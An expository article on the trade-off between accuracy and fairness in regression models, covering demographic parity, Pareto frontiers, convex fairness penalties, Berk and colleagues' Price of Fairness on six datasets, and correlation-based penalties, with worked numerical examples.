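# The price of fairness in regression: trade-off curves between accuracy and fairness, and how to compute them

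## Accuracy, fairness and the curve between them when the prediction is a number

Regression predicts a number rather than a category: a salary, an insurance premium, a crime rate, the cost of a patient's care next year. A regression model learns from past cases, and companies and public bodies use its predictions to set prices, divide budgets and rank applicants. When the predictions run higher for one group than for another, the designer may want to narrow the difference. Narrowing it usually makes the predictions fit the recorded numbers less well, and the price of fairness is how much worse the fit becomes.

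Suppose a university predicts each applicant's average grade at the end of the first year, on a scale from 0 to 100, from school marks and test scores. It wants the predictions to be fair between women and men, so gender is the protected attribute, the characteristic that defines the groups. If three students earn 60, 70 and 80 and the model predicted 64, 70 and 74, the errors are 4, 0 and 6 points. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of their squares, 16, 0 and 36, which is about 17.3. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one error of ten points counts as much as a hundred errors of one point.

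No model can bring the MSE to zero, because students with identical applications go on to earn different grades. The best possible predictor, m(x), is the average grade of all students whose application looks like x. The MSE of any predictor f then splits into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²]

Here Y is the recorded grade and X the application. The term with Y and m is noise, which no model can remove, and the term with m and f is the excess error. If the noise is 50 and the university's model has an MSE of 60, its excess error is 10. A fairer model with an MSE of 90 has 1.5 times the MSE but four times the excess error, so the increase in error can look small or large depending on which figure an author reports. The best possible predictor also depends on what X contains. An aware predictor takes the protected attribute as an input, and an unaware one does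 not.

### Three kinds of fairness

Demographic parity requires the predictions to have the same distribution in every group. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, write the condition as

P[f(X) ≥ z | A = a] = P[f(X) ≥ z] for every group a and every number z,

where A is the protected attribute. For the university, the share of women with a predicted grade of at least 60 must equal the share of men, and the same must hold at 61, at 75 and at every other mark. A common measure of departure from parity is the KS gap (after Kolmogorov and Smirnov): the largest difference, over all thresholds, between two groups' shares of predictions at or below the threshold. Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013), who brought group fairness to linear regression, used a looser condition. They constrained only the groups' averages, either of the predictions or of the residuals (what remains of the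 recorded outcome after subtracting the prediction), and left the rest of the distribution free.

Another idea is that people with similar outcomes should receive similar predictions. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, pair each person in one group with each person in the other and penalise the difference between their predictions, more heavily the closer their recorded outcomes are. For example, if a woman and a man both earned a grade of 72, the model should have predicted about the same grade for both. This comparison makes sense only if the recorded outcomes reliably reflect what people achieved. An older tradition of individual fairness compares people by their features instead. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, take this approach, measuring how far each person's prediction is from a weighted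 average of the predictions for similar people.

Fairness can also concern the size of the errors. A model that predicts men's grades to within three points but women's only to within ten serves women worse, even if its average prediction is right for both groups. Agarwal and colleagues formalise this as bounded group loss, which requires the average prediction error within each group to stay below a chosen level ζ. The errors need not be equal, so there is no need to make predictions worse for one group to match the group that is hardest to predict. If no model gets below ζ for some group, Agarwal and colleagues advise collecting more data on that group or finding more informative features.

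A model can satisfy some of these ideas of fairness and violate others. A model that predicts every grade exactly has zero error in both groups and gives equal predictions to people with equal outcomes. But if women's and men's grades have different distributions, so do the predictions, and the model violates demographic parity. Enforcing parity would then make even this perfect model less accurate, while enforcing bounded group loss would not.

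### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

Suppose the university has fitted five models and measured each on students whose grades it already knows. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | MSE | KS gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.40 | yes |
| B | 80 | 0.30 | no: C is better on both |
| C | 78 | 0.20 | yes |
| D | 90 | 0.10 | no: E has the same MSE and a smaller gap |
| E | 90 | 0 | yes |

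One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on at least one. C dominates B, and E dominates D. Nothing dominates A, C or E, so these three make up the Pareto frontier. Moving from any of them to another lowers one number but raises the other. The choice among the three depends on how much parity is worth, which the table does not show.

Little, Weylandt and Allen (2022), in *To the Fairness Frontier and Beyond*, give a simple procedure for longer lists. It sorts the models from fairest to least fair, then goes down the list and keeps a model only if it is more accurate than every model kept so far. Here it keeps E, drops D, keeps C, drops B and keeps A. The resulting curve has steps, with a best available MSE of 90 when the permitted gap is below 0.20, 78 when it is at least 0.20 but below 0.40, and 60 when it is 0.40 or more.

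A frontier of this kind describes only the models being compared. Another learning algorithm might produce a sixth model that dominates C, which would move the curve. Finding the lowest error that any model could reach at a given level of unfairness requires a mathematical argument about the population, and researchers have found such arguments for only some fairness definitions.

### Two ways to trace the curve

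In practice nobody starts with a finished list. Researchers generate the models by solving an optimisation problem many times over, and the problem comes in two main forms. The penalty form is

minimise MSE(f) + λ × unfairness(f),

where λ, the fairness weight, is zero or positive. At λ = 0 the solution is the ordinary unconstrained model, and larger values buy more fairness with more error. Wei and Niethammer (2020), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, observe that almost all methods which build fairness into training have this shape. The capped form is

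minimise MSE(f) subject to unfairness(f) ≤ ε,

solved for a series of caps ε.

The two forms do not always find the same models. Among A, C and E from the table, no value of λ gives C the lowest penalised score. The scores are 60 + 0.40λ for A, 78 + 0.20λ for C and 90 for E, so C beats A only if λ is above 90 and beats E only if λ is below 60. As λ rises, the solution switches directly from A to E at λ = 75, where A and E both score 90 and C scores 93. But a cap of 0.20 rules out A and leaves C as the most accurate remaining model.

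The reason is easy to see on a graph, where the straight line from A to E passes through an MSE of 75 at a gap of 0.20 and C sits above it at 78, in a dent in the frontier. Minimising a weighted sum is like pushing a straight ruler against the curve from below, and a ruler cannot touch the inside of a dent. Emmerich and Deutz prove in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* that a weighted sum can reach every point of a convex frontier, which has no dents, but in general cannot reach every point of other frontiers. A frontier is convex whenever the error and the penalty are both convex functions of the model's parameters, as they are for a linear model with MSE and a suitably chosen penalty. Neural networks have no such guarantee, so Wei and Niethammer minimise the larger of two weighted terms instead of their sum. For the university, the larger of (MSE − 60) and 90 × (KS gap) is 36 for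 A, 30 for E and 18 for C, so minimising it selects C.

The university could also flip a coin for each applicant to choose between A and E. The expected MSE is then 75 and the KS gap 0.20, which dominates C. Agarwal and colleagues allow such mixtures because they remove every dent in the trade-off curve. But two applicants with identical files can then receive different predictions, and Little and colleagues note that randomisation can conflict with requirements of transparency and auditing. The dents remain where a regulator forbids randomisation.

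It is less clear how much the dents matter outside invented tables. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) compares policies for admitting 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme, using one fairness measure for the admissions and another for the results afterwards. Policies from a weighted-sum search and from a search of the Wei and Niethammer type had the same estimated value, 0.22, but the weighted-sum policy was less fair on both measures (0.26 against 0.09, and 0.08 against 0.06). This shows that the loss can occur, but the dataset is small and the problem is admissions, so it doesn't show how common the loss is in regression.

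Both forms can return dominated models. Under a cap of 0.10, the university's solver could return D instead of E because their MSEs tie, even though E dominates D. Penalty sweeps go wrong when the optimiser only approximates the minimum. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) tested FRAPPÉ, which learns a correction to a trained model's predictions by gradient descent, and found that its curve bends into a "hook" as the penalty grows, with MSE rising and no gain in parity. Wei and Niethammer add that evenly spaced values of λ tend to give models that clump together along the curve. It is sensible to treat the output of any sweep as a list of candidates and filter out the dominated ones.

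Berk and colleagues define the Price of Fairness as the lowest error possible under the cap divided by the unconstrained model's error. The phrase comes from operations research, where Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis used it in 2011 to mean the share of the maximum total benefit that is lost when resources are divided fairly among several parties.

### What changes from yes/no decisions

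Most research on algorithmic fairness concerns yes/no decisions, where the frontier is simple to describe. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) proves that, for a wide range of group fairness measures, the frontier consists of rules that apply group-specific thresholds to each person's probability of success. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) traces the whole curve for demographic parity by using λ to shift the usual cut-off of one half in opposite directions for the two groups.

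In a yes/no problem, each group has one acceptance rate, and parity means that these rates are equal. A regression model has no single cut-off to adjust, so parity must hold at every threshold, which is an infinite set of conditions. Any cut-off somebody later applies to the scores will then satisfy parity too. Equal averages do not guarantee this. Suppose the model predicts 65 for every woman, 55 for half the men and 75 for the other half. The averages are equal, but a scholarship for everyone above 70 goes to half the men and no women.

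Fairness conditional on the true outcome is much harder to check when the outcome is a number. For a yes/no outcome, an auditor can sort people into those who repaid a loan and those who did not, then compare the groups within each set. This doesn't work for grades recorded to several decimals because each true value may occur only once in the data, as Berk and colleagues point out. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, work around this by training a separate classifier to identify a person's group. If the classifier does better with both the outcome and the prediction than with the outcome alone, the prediction carries extra information about the group. In a simulation with 1,000 cases where the two groups' prediction errors differed only in spread, their measure, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.32, against about zero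 for fair predictions. A comparison of averages would have missed the difference. Steinberg and colleagues acknowledge that when the classifier does badly, it is hard to tell whether the predictions are fair or the classifier is poor.

The condition may also be impossible to meet. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, study equalized odds, which requires predictions to be independent of the group among people with the same true outcome. They prove that a model that gives each input one fixed output can satisfy it only under restrictive conditions on the data. Randomised predictions allow a non-trivial solution under mild assumptions, but they again treat identical applicants differently.

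Errors in regression also have a size and a unit. Unlike a yes/no decision, which is either right or wrong, a predicted grade can be two points too high or twenty too low, and an insurer can overcharge by one euro or by a thousand. If the university changes its scale from 0–100 to 0–10, every MSE in the table shrinks by a factor of 100 while the KS gaps stay the same, so the jump from A to E happens at λ = 0.75 instead of λ = 75. A value of λ therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the target's unit, and values from different datasets aren't comparable.

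Finally, a constant prediction satisfies demographic parity. A model that forecasts 65 for every applicant has a KS gap of zero but is useless to the admissions office. The equivalent in a yes/no problem is accepting everyone, but a regression model can move towards a constant gradually. Suppose its predictions average 70 for women and 60 for men. Pulling every prediction halfway towards 65 cuts the difference in averages from ten points to five, but changes neither the order of the applicants nor the KS gap. Berk and colleagues note that a constant minimises all of their penalties, so their models approach a constant as λ grows. Bounded group loss is harder to satisfy in this way, because with squared error a constant fails whenever ζ is smaller than the variance of the outcomes within some group.

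## Convex fairness penalties and the Price of Fairness on six datasets

The Price of Fairness comes from a study that Berk and seven colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania completed in June 2017. They wanted to compare how much accuracy models lose when they are made fairer in different fields, from credit cards to prison sentences. They used linear regression and logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes/no outcome such as passing an exam. They defined a small family of fairness penalties and traced a trade-off curve for each penalty on each of six datasets. They then needed a common scale to compare the curves.

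### Penalties on pairs of people

A linear model multiplies each feature of a person by a coefficient and adds up the results, which gives the prediction w·x. The penalties compare w·xᵢ with w·xⱼ for cross pairs, meaning one person i from group 1 and one person j from group 2, with a weight d for how close their recorded outcomes are. For numerical outcomes, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, Berk and colleagues used

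d(y, y′) = exp(−(y − y′)²).

A pair of people with equal outcomes gets a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.37 if their outcomes differ by one standard deviation and to 0.02 if they differ by two.

The individual penalty squares each difference and then averages:

f₁(w) = (1/n₁n₂) Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) (w·xᵢ − w·xⱼ)²

The group penalty averages the differences and then squares the result:

f₂(w) = [(1/n₁n₂) Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) (w·xᵢ − w·xⱼ)]²

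Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and the sums run over all pairs with one member from each group. The order of squaring and averaging matters because differences of opposite sign can cancel only if they are averaged before they are squared.

Take four students at the university, where grades average 70 with a standard deviation of 10. One woman and one man earned 60, and another woman and another man earned 80. The model predicted 66 and 74 for the women and 62 and 78 for the men. In standard deviations, the four cross pairs look like this:

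| Woman's and man's recorded grades | Difference in predictions | Weight d | Weighted difference | Weighted square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | +0.4 | 1 | +0.400 | 0.160 |
| 80 and 80 | −0.4 | 1 | −0.400 | 0.160 |
| 60 and 80 | −1.2 | 0.018 | −0.022 | 0.026 |
| 80 and 60 | +1.2 | 0.018 | +0.022 | 0.026 |
| Average | | | 0 | 0.093 |

The group penalty is zero and the individual penalty is 0.093. The model rates the weaker woman above the man with the same grade and marks down the stronger woman by the same amount. These differences cancel in the group penalty, but the stronger woman could still miss a scholarship because she was marked down.

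For yes/no outcomes Berk and colleagues added a hybrid penalty. It gives a pair the weight 1 if the two outcomes agree and 0 if they don't, and it computes one squared average for the pairs with a positive outcome and another for the pairs with a negative outcome:

f₃(w) = (average difference among positive pairs)² + (average difference among negative pairs)²

If 80 counts as a pass and 60 as a fail, the hybrid penalty in the example is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. Differences can still cancel among the students who passed or among those who failed, but favouring a failing woman no longer offsets disadvantaging a passing one.

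If d is the same for every pair, the group penalty is the squared difference between the groups' average predictions. Setting it to zero then gives the equal-averages condition of Calders and colleagues, which is much weaker than demographic parity.

Berk and colleagues judge similarity by recorded outcomes, so they do not need a separate measure of how similar two people are for the task at hand. The individual fairness that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 requires such a measure. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes this as a serious obstacle, since agreeing on a measure would already mean solving a hard problem of fairness. A review, *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), describes penalties of the same pairwise form whose weights depend on the distance between people's features. Berk and colleagues, however,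 have to trust the recorded outcomes. In their sentencing data the outcome is the sentence the judge imposed, so the penalty compares women and men who received similar sentences, whatever crimes they had committed.

### Why the curve is easy to compute

The recorded outcomes are known before training, so each weight d is a fixed number. The individual penalty is then a weighted sum of squares of linear functions of w, and the group penalty is the square of a single linear function. Both penalties and the MSE are convex, so their sum is too. This means that if no small change to the coefficients improves the score, no large change does either. A standard solver can therefore find the best model for every fairness weight λ, and because the frontier is convex, a sweep over λ can trace all of it.

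The KS gap is not convex. On a finite sample, it stays constant under small changes in the coefficients and then jumps when someone's prediction crosses a threshold, so it gives a solver no useful gradient. For logistic regression, Berk and colleagues apply the penalties to the score w·x rather than to the probability computed from it, which keeps that problem convex too.

The full training problem has a third term:

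minimise loss(w) + λ f(w) + γ‖w‖₂

The γ term keeps the coefficients small, usually to limit overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data that don't recur in new data. The term had a large effect on the results.

Berk and colleagues ran every experiment with both a single model and separate models. A single model uses the same coefficients for everybody and does not take the protected attribute as an input, so it is an unaware predictor, although the training procedure uses the attribute to compute the penalty. Separate models have one set of coefficients for each group, w₁ and w₂, which makes the predictor aware. In principle, separate models should never do worse, because w₁ and w₂ can be equal.

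### The definition and its limits at both ends

The fairness penalties have different scales on different datasets, so the raw curves can't be compared in numbers. The Price of Fairness (PoF) therefore sets the cap as a fraction α of the unfairness of the unconstrained model, w*:

PoF(α) = min { MSE(w) : f(w) ≤ α f(w*) } / MSE(w*)

A PoF(0.5) of 1.10 means halving the penalty raises the lowest attainable MSE by 10 per cent. At α = 1 the price is 1, because w* meets the cap. It is never below 1, because no model in the class has a lower MSE than w*. The price rises or stays the same as α falls, because a tighter cap leaves fewer models to choose from.

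The Price of Fairness also has an upper limit, because a constant prediction meets every cap and the best constant has an MSE equal to the variance of the outcome. If the unconstrained model explains a share R² of that variance, the price can't exceed 1/(1 − R²), which is 5 for a model that explains 80 per cent of the variance but only 1.11 for one that explains 10 per cent. A low price can therefore mean that meeting the cap adds little error, or that the unconstrained model was little more accurate than a constant.

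### A case to solve by hand

With a few simplifying assumptions the whole curve has a formula. Suppose the features have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated, and the outcome is w*·X plus noise with variance σ². The MSE of any linear model is then σ² + ‖w − w*‖², where the second term is the excess error. Let d = 1 for every pair, and let v be the difference between the two groups' average features. The difference between the groups' average predictions is v·w, so the group penalty is (v·w)², and the problem for a given λ is

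minimise ‖w − w*‖² + λ(v·w)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = w* − λ(v·w)v. Taking the product of both sides with v gives

v·w = v·w* / (1 + λ‖v‖²).

The fraction α compares squared gaps, so its square root compares the gaps themselves:

√α = 1 / (1 + λ‖v‖²)

Putting this back into the equation for w gives the excess error:

‖w − w*‖² = (1 − √α)² (v·w*)² / ‖v‖²

Suppose the university uses two features, school marks and test scores, with w* = (0.6, 0.3). The groups differ by one standard deviation in average school marks and not at all in test scores, so v = (1, 0). With a noise of 0.55, the outcome has a variance of 1. The last column of the table gives the price under the individual penalty, again with d = 1 and groups of equal size.

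| α | λ for the group penalty | Gap in average predictions | Excess error | PoF, group penalty | PoF, individual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.031 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.090 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| 0 | no finite value | 0 | 0.360 | 1.65 | 1.82 |

Error rises slowly at first as a model is made fairer, then faster as it approaches full fairness. This is partly because α is a fraction of the penalty, which is the square of the gap. A model with half the penalty still has 71 per cent of the gap. Halving the gap requires α = 1/4 and adds a quarter as much error as closing it completely. A similar square-root law holds when the whole distributions of predictions have to agree, not only their averages.

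At α = 0 the group penalty leaves the coefficients (0, 0.3), so the model doesn't use school marks, where the groups differ, but still uses test scores. The individual penalty makes both coefficients zero. For two people drawn at random, one from each group, the average squared difference is 2.5 in school marks (0.75 of variance from each group, plus 1 for the difference between the groups) and 2 in test scores. The penalty is therefore 2.5w₁² + 2w₂², where w₁ and w₂ are now the two coefficients, and it is zero only when both coefficients are. The model then predicts the same value for everyone, and the price reaches its maximum of 1/0.55, or 1.82.

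For the group penalty, the formula also holds with the more realistic weights, which decline as the difference in outcomes grows. The penalty is still the square of a single linear function of w, so we only need to replace v with the weighted average difference in features across the pairs.

### Six datasets, two of them with numerical outcomes

Only two of the six datasets have numeric outcomes. The other four have yes/no outcomes, and for these Berk and colleagues trained logistic models and scored the predicted probabilities by MSE.

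| Dataset | Outcome | Cases | Features | Smaller group | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | violent crime rate | 1,994 | 128 | 227 | race |
| Sentencing | length of prison sentence | 5,969 | 17 | 385 | gender |
| Adult | income above $50,000 | 32,561 | 14 | 10,771 | gender |
| COMPAS | violent reoffending within two years | 3,373 | 19 | 1,455 | race |
| Default | default on credit card payments | 30,000 | 24 | 11,888 | gender |
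| Law School | passing the bar exam | 27,478 | 36 | 12,079 | gender |

In Communities and Crime each case is a whole community, which Berk and colleagues assigned to a group by its racial makeup.

They measured error and unfairness by 10-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. For Adult, Default and Law School, they ran this procedure on three random samples, each containing 30 to 50 per cent of the cases. They also used cross-validation to choose γ for each λ, taking the value with the lowest sum of test error and λ times the test penalty.

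The number of cross pairs grows quickly with group size, and Communities and Crime has 227 × 1,767, or about 401,000. Berk and colleagues used a random sample of pairs twice the size of the smaller group, which is 454 pairs for Communities and Crime and 770 for Sentencing. They report that adding more pairs did not improve the curves much, and that the solver became unstable with many pairs when they combined the individual penalty with yes/no outcomes.

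### What the curves look like

Berk and colleagues plot the Price of Fairness as curves, so the datasets are compared by the shapes of their curves. Under the individual penalty, the curves for Adult, Communities and Crime, Law School and Sentencing bend gently, and error rises at a nearly constant rate as fairness improves. For COMPAS and Default, the penalty can fall to a certain level with almost no increase in error, but reducing it further raises error steeply.

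On the common scale of the PoF, the price of fairness is mild on COMPAS and Sentencing, while on Communities and Crime and on Law School it rises steadily as α falls. The two datasets with numerical outcomes therefore differ in price, but on each of them all the penalties and both kinds of model give nearly the same PoF curve. On Default, by contrast, the price of group and hybrid fairness rises considerably, while that of individual fairness hardly changes.

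Before the rescaling, individual fairness reduces accuracy more than group fairness does along the whole curve on four of the datasets. On the other two, COMPAS and Default, group fairness can reduce accuracy more at low levels of unfairness. These exceptions are surprising because, for any given model, the group penalty is never larger than the individual one. The square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares (a case of Jensen's inequality), and weights of at most 1 don't change that. Any model that meets a cap on the individual penalty therefore meets the same cap on the group penalty, so group fairness should never reduce accuracy more than individual fairness does.

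Training a separate model for each group barely improved the curve on almost all of the real datasets, and at some values of λ it made the curve worse. This was also a surprise, because the university example suggests that separate models should help a great deal. There, a model that knows each applicant's gender can lower every prediction in one group by 0.3 and raise every prediction in the other by 0.3, which closes the gap at an excess error of 0.09 instead of 0.36 and reduces the PoF from 1.65 to 1.16. On the real datasets, the PoF differed clearly in two cases. On Law School, a single model has a much higher PoF for group fairness, as the example would suggest, but on Adult it has a much lower PoF for individual fairness.

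Berk and colleagues conclude that the debate over whether models may use race or gender could matter less than people expect, at least for linear and logistic models on these datasets. The Law School result is a reason to apply this conclusion cautiously.

### Overfitting and the exceptions

They attribute both surprises to overfitting. Separate models have twice as many coefficients, and one of the two learns only from the smaller group. In Communities and Crime, that model has to estimate 128 coefficients from about 204 communities, the number left from 227 after a tenth are set aside for testing. Such a model can fit its training data closely and predict badly on other data. Cross-validation therefore selects a larger γ, which shrinks the coefficients and removes much of the advantage of separate models.

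The group penalty has a related weakness, since it constrains only one average. A model can bring the gap to zero on the training cases, but the gap on the test cases will differ slightly from zero by chance. Cross-validation multiplies this leftover gap by λ, so when λ is large it tends to select a large γ, which shrinks all of the coefficients and with them any gap. Berk and colleagues observed that γ rises with λ, and that under every penalty the models ended up as constants. The group penalty alone does not require a constant model, as the coefficients (0, 0.3) in the example show. The measured price of strict group fairness is therefore probably too high, because it includes the accuracy lost by guarding against chance differences in small samples.

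This matters most for the two datasets with numerical outcomes, which have by far the smallest minority groups. Their curves show what a designer could achieve with that much data and a linear model. With more data, separate models and group fairness might both have reduced accuracy less.

### Problems with a relative measure

The PoF compares each model with its own starting point, regardless of how unfair that starting point was. A second university might be identical to the first except that its groups differ by only half a standard deviation in school marks, so v = (0.5, 0). The PoF formula depends on the direction of v but not on its length, so both universities have the same PoF at every α. But the second university's unconstrained model has a penalty of 0.09, against 0.36 at the first, so it starts out as fair as the first university's model becomes after its MSE rises by 16 per cent.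 If the second university also has less noise in its grades, say 0.45, its PoF(1/4) rises to 1.20, and fairness seems to require a larger loss of accuracy there even though its predictions are fairer at every α.

The group and individual fairness penalties have different starting values, so α = 1/2 stands for a different amount of unfairness under each. Berk and colleagues give this warning themselves. A shorter version of their paper gives it, alongside the point about Jensen's inequality, as another reason why group fairness can have a higher Price of Fairness than individual fairness.

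The ceiling complicates comparisons between datasets. Berk and colleagues acknowledge that linear models predict poorly on some of their data, and they cite earlier work that found this for Default. They reasonably aimed to study the trade-off rather than build the most accurate models, but a weak model can't have a high PoF. Readers need the R² of the unconstrained model next to the PoF to tell whether a low PoF means that fairness requires little loss of accuracy or that the model was weak to begin with.

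They also claim in their introduction that fairness "will always come at a cost" in accuracy. This holds when the starting point is the most accurate model in its class, as the definition of the PoF requires, but systems in use are often much less accurate than that. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) looks at property tax assessments in US counties, where the assessed value in effect predicts the sale price. Between 2018 and 2023, the counties with more accurate assessments also tended to have fairer ones. Current assessments do badly on both counts, so a better model could improve both at once. Such a county would learn little from the PoF, which measures lost accuracy relative to the most accurate model rather than the one the county now uses.

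### Problems with the penalties

A perfect model has low penalties because it gives similar predictions to people with similar outcomes. In the four-student example, the model that predicted 66, 74, 62 and 78 has an individual penalty of 0.093, which would have fallen to 0.037 if it had predicted all four grades exactly. One could therefore object that the penalties are an odd way to reward accuracy a second time. Berk and colleagues reply that perfect models almost never exist, and that between two models of similar accuracy, the penalties are lower for the one that treats similar people in the two groups more alike.

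But 0.037 is not zero. The woman with 60 and the man with 80 still form a pair with a small weight, and a large enough λ would pull even the perfect model away from the truth. Predicting 70 for everybody reduces the penalty to zero. Berk and colleagues call this end of the curve perfectly fair but trivial, and they offer no way to rule it out. The prices near α = 0 under the individual penalty are therefore prices of models that nobody would use.

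Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, raise a different complaint, that the penalty can make predictions worse for one group without benefiting the other. They trained logistic models on three samples of US employment data with a version of the individual penalty, and recorded the errors for men and women as the penalty grew. In all three samples, the penalty led to models well away from the Pareto frontier of the two errors, meaning that another model would have had a lower error for one group and no higher error for the other.

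This doesn't contradict the convexity argument. A penalised model has the lowest overall error for its level of unfairness, and a model with lower errors for both groups could still have a higher penalty. Tanji and colleagues think a designer should not accept larger errors for both women and men in order to make their predictions more alike. Their method first restricts the choice to models in which neither group's error can fall without the other's rising, and then picks the one with the lowest penalty. On 102 employment and commuting datasets, it gave an average individual penalty of 0.295 on test data, against 0.343 for ordinary training with equal group weights, with almost the same accuracy (76.3 and 76.4 per cent). The reduction is only about 14 per cent, so a designer who wants much more fairness than that would have to choose a model outside this restricted set.

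### Similar features instead of similar outcomes

Zhao and Ng turn their comparison of people with similar features into a training penalty. For each person i they compute a residual,

rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ f(xⱼ),

and the penalty is the average of rᵢ². The weights Pᵢⱼ add up to 1, are larger for people with more similar features, and are zero beyond a set distance. The comparison is no longer between two groups. The protected attribute comes in earlier, when Zhao and Ng remove from the features the directions in which the groups' averages differ, so that two people who differ mainly in those directions count as similar.

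Averaging over neighbours lets positive and negative differences cancel, which the individual penalty of Berk and colleagues prevents. In Zhao and Ng's example, a person with a prediction of 0.5 has two neighbours with predictions of 0 and 1, so the residual is zero although the person differs from each neighbour by 0.5. Zhao and Ng accept this because they want a score that shows which individuals get an unusual prediction. They also check the results with the average absolute difference between the predictions of similar people, where differences can't cancel.

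Zhao and Ng's models are small neural networks, so sweeping over λ isn't guaranteed to trace the frontier. They treat the 13 values of λ they tried, from 0 to 500, as 13 candidate models and plot each one's error and unfairness on test data. On Insurance, which has 1,338 people and their medical charges, all 13 were Pareto-efficient, so every gain in fairness reduced accuracy. On Employee Salary, which has 10,000 employees, 11 of the 13 were Pareto-efficient.

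The two models that failed on Employee Salary were the one with no penalty and the one with the smallest penalty, λ = 0.1. The table shows some of the other models. RMSE is the square root of the MSE, and the gap is the average absolute difference between similar employees' predictions on a logarithmic scale. A gap of 0.083 corresponds to a salary difference of about 8 or 9 per cent.

| Penalty on Employee Salary | λ | RMSE | Gap between similar employees |
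|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5,252 | 0.083 |
| Residual penalty | 0.3 | 5,097 | 0.074 |
| Residual penalty | 1 | 5,586 | 0.063 |
| Penalty on every pair of neighbours | 0.1 | 10,749 | 0.033 |

With λ = 0.3 both the error and the gap were lower than with no penalty. Berk and colleagues distinguish sharply between a complexity penalty, which helps a model predict new cases, and a fairness penalty, which serves a separate goal. Here the fairness penalty seems to have improved prediction as well as fairness, which makes sense because pulling each prediction towards those of similar people also smooths out noise. The improvement in RMSE is only 3 per cent and comes from a single split of the data, so it could be chance. At λ = 1 the usual trade-off returns, with an MSE 13 per cent higher and a gap 24 per cent smaller than with no penalty.

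The pairwise penalty, which applies to every pair of neighbours, is closest in form to the individual penalty of 2017. Even at the smallest non-zero weight on the grid, it doubled the RMSE, and so quadrupled the MSE, while cutting the gap by 60 per cent. Zhao and Ng found that the residual penalty often left more accurate models to choose from, and that the pairwise penalty made similar people's predictions more alike.

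Plotting the achieved gap in its own units shows how unfair each model is as well as how much it has improved, which avoids the main weakness of the PoF. Similarity is still difficult to define, though. When Zhao and Ng widened the neighbourhoods on Employee Salary from the closest 5 per cent of pairs to 25 per cent, the RMSE rose from 5,371 to 6,674. They also warn that a model can treat similar individuals consistently and still produce systematic differences between demographic groups.

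## Penalties on correlation and other dependence between prediction and group

Demographic parity requires a person's predicted grade to be statistically independent of the person's group, so that knowing the grade does not help anyone guess the group. A natural penalty therefore measures how far the two are from independence. The measures in use range from a difference in averages to mutual information. The stronger ones detect more kinds of unfairness but are harder to optimise. Only some of the measures can handle a protected attribute such as age, which has no groups to compare unless someone divides it into bands.

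The earlier scholarship example, with new numbers, shows how the weak measures differ from the strong ones. The two groups are the same size, and the model now predicts 50 for everyone in group 1 and either 30 or 70, with equal chance, for each person in group 2. The averages are equal, but a cut-off at 60 selects half of group 2 and nobody in group 1, and the KS gap is 0.5.

### Equal averages and zero correlation

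The equal-averages condition of Calders and colleagues is the weakest. For a linear model it adds one linear equation, v·w = 0, to the training problem, where v is again the difference in the groups' average features. The problem stays convex and has a direct solution.

With two groups, zero correlation is the same condition. If A is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and p is the share of people with A = 1, then

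Cov(f(X), A) = p(1 − p) × (difference in average predictions).

The correlation is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations. In the scholarship example, all of these numbers are zero.

Unlike a difference between groups, covariance works for a continuous attribute such as age, but it detects only a straight-line trend. Suppose an insurer's predicted costs fall steadily from age 20 to 50 and then rise at the same rate from 50 to 80. If its customers are spread evenly over these ages, the correlation between predicted cost and age is zero, even though predicted costs are far higher for the youngest and oldest customers than for those in the middle.

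### The share of variance that the attribute explains

In 2018 Junpei Komiyama and colleagues proposed a bound that covers several protected attributes at once, continuous or not. Their method first regresses every feature on the protected attributes and keeps only the residuals, u, which are uncorrelated with the attributes. It then predicts with both:

f = α·a + β·u

Here a contains the protected attributes. Because a and u are uncorrelated, the variance of the predictions splits into two parts, and the measure of unfairness is the share that comes from the attributes:

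share = Var(α·a) / [Var(α·a) + Var(β·u)] ≤ r

At r = 0 the coefficients α must be zero, and at r = 1 the cap has no effect. The predictor is aware even at r = 0, since computing someone's residuals requires their protected attribute.

The cap isn't convex. A large α satisfies it with either a large β or −β, but averaging the two solutions gives β = 0, where α must also be zero. Komiyama and colleagues avoided this problem by converting the optimization into an equivalent convex one with quadratic constraints.

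Scutari, Panero and Proissl (2021), in *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty*, replaced it with something simpler. They penalise only the coefficients of the protected attributes:

minimise Σ(yᵢ − α·aᵢ − β·uᵢ)² + λ‖α‖²

The solution for β is ordinary least squares for every λ. The solution for α is (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy, where A is the matrix of everyone's protected attributes and I is the identity matrix. As λ rises, the attributes' share of the variance falls steadily, so a one-dimensional search finds the λ that brings it to r.

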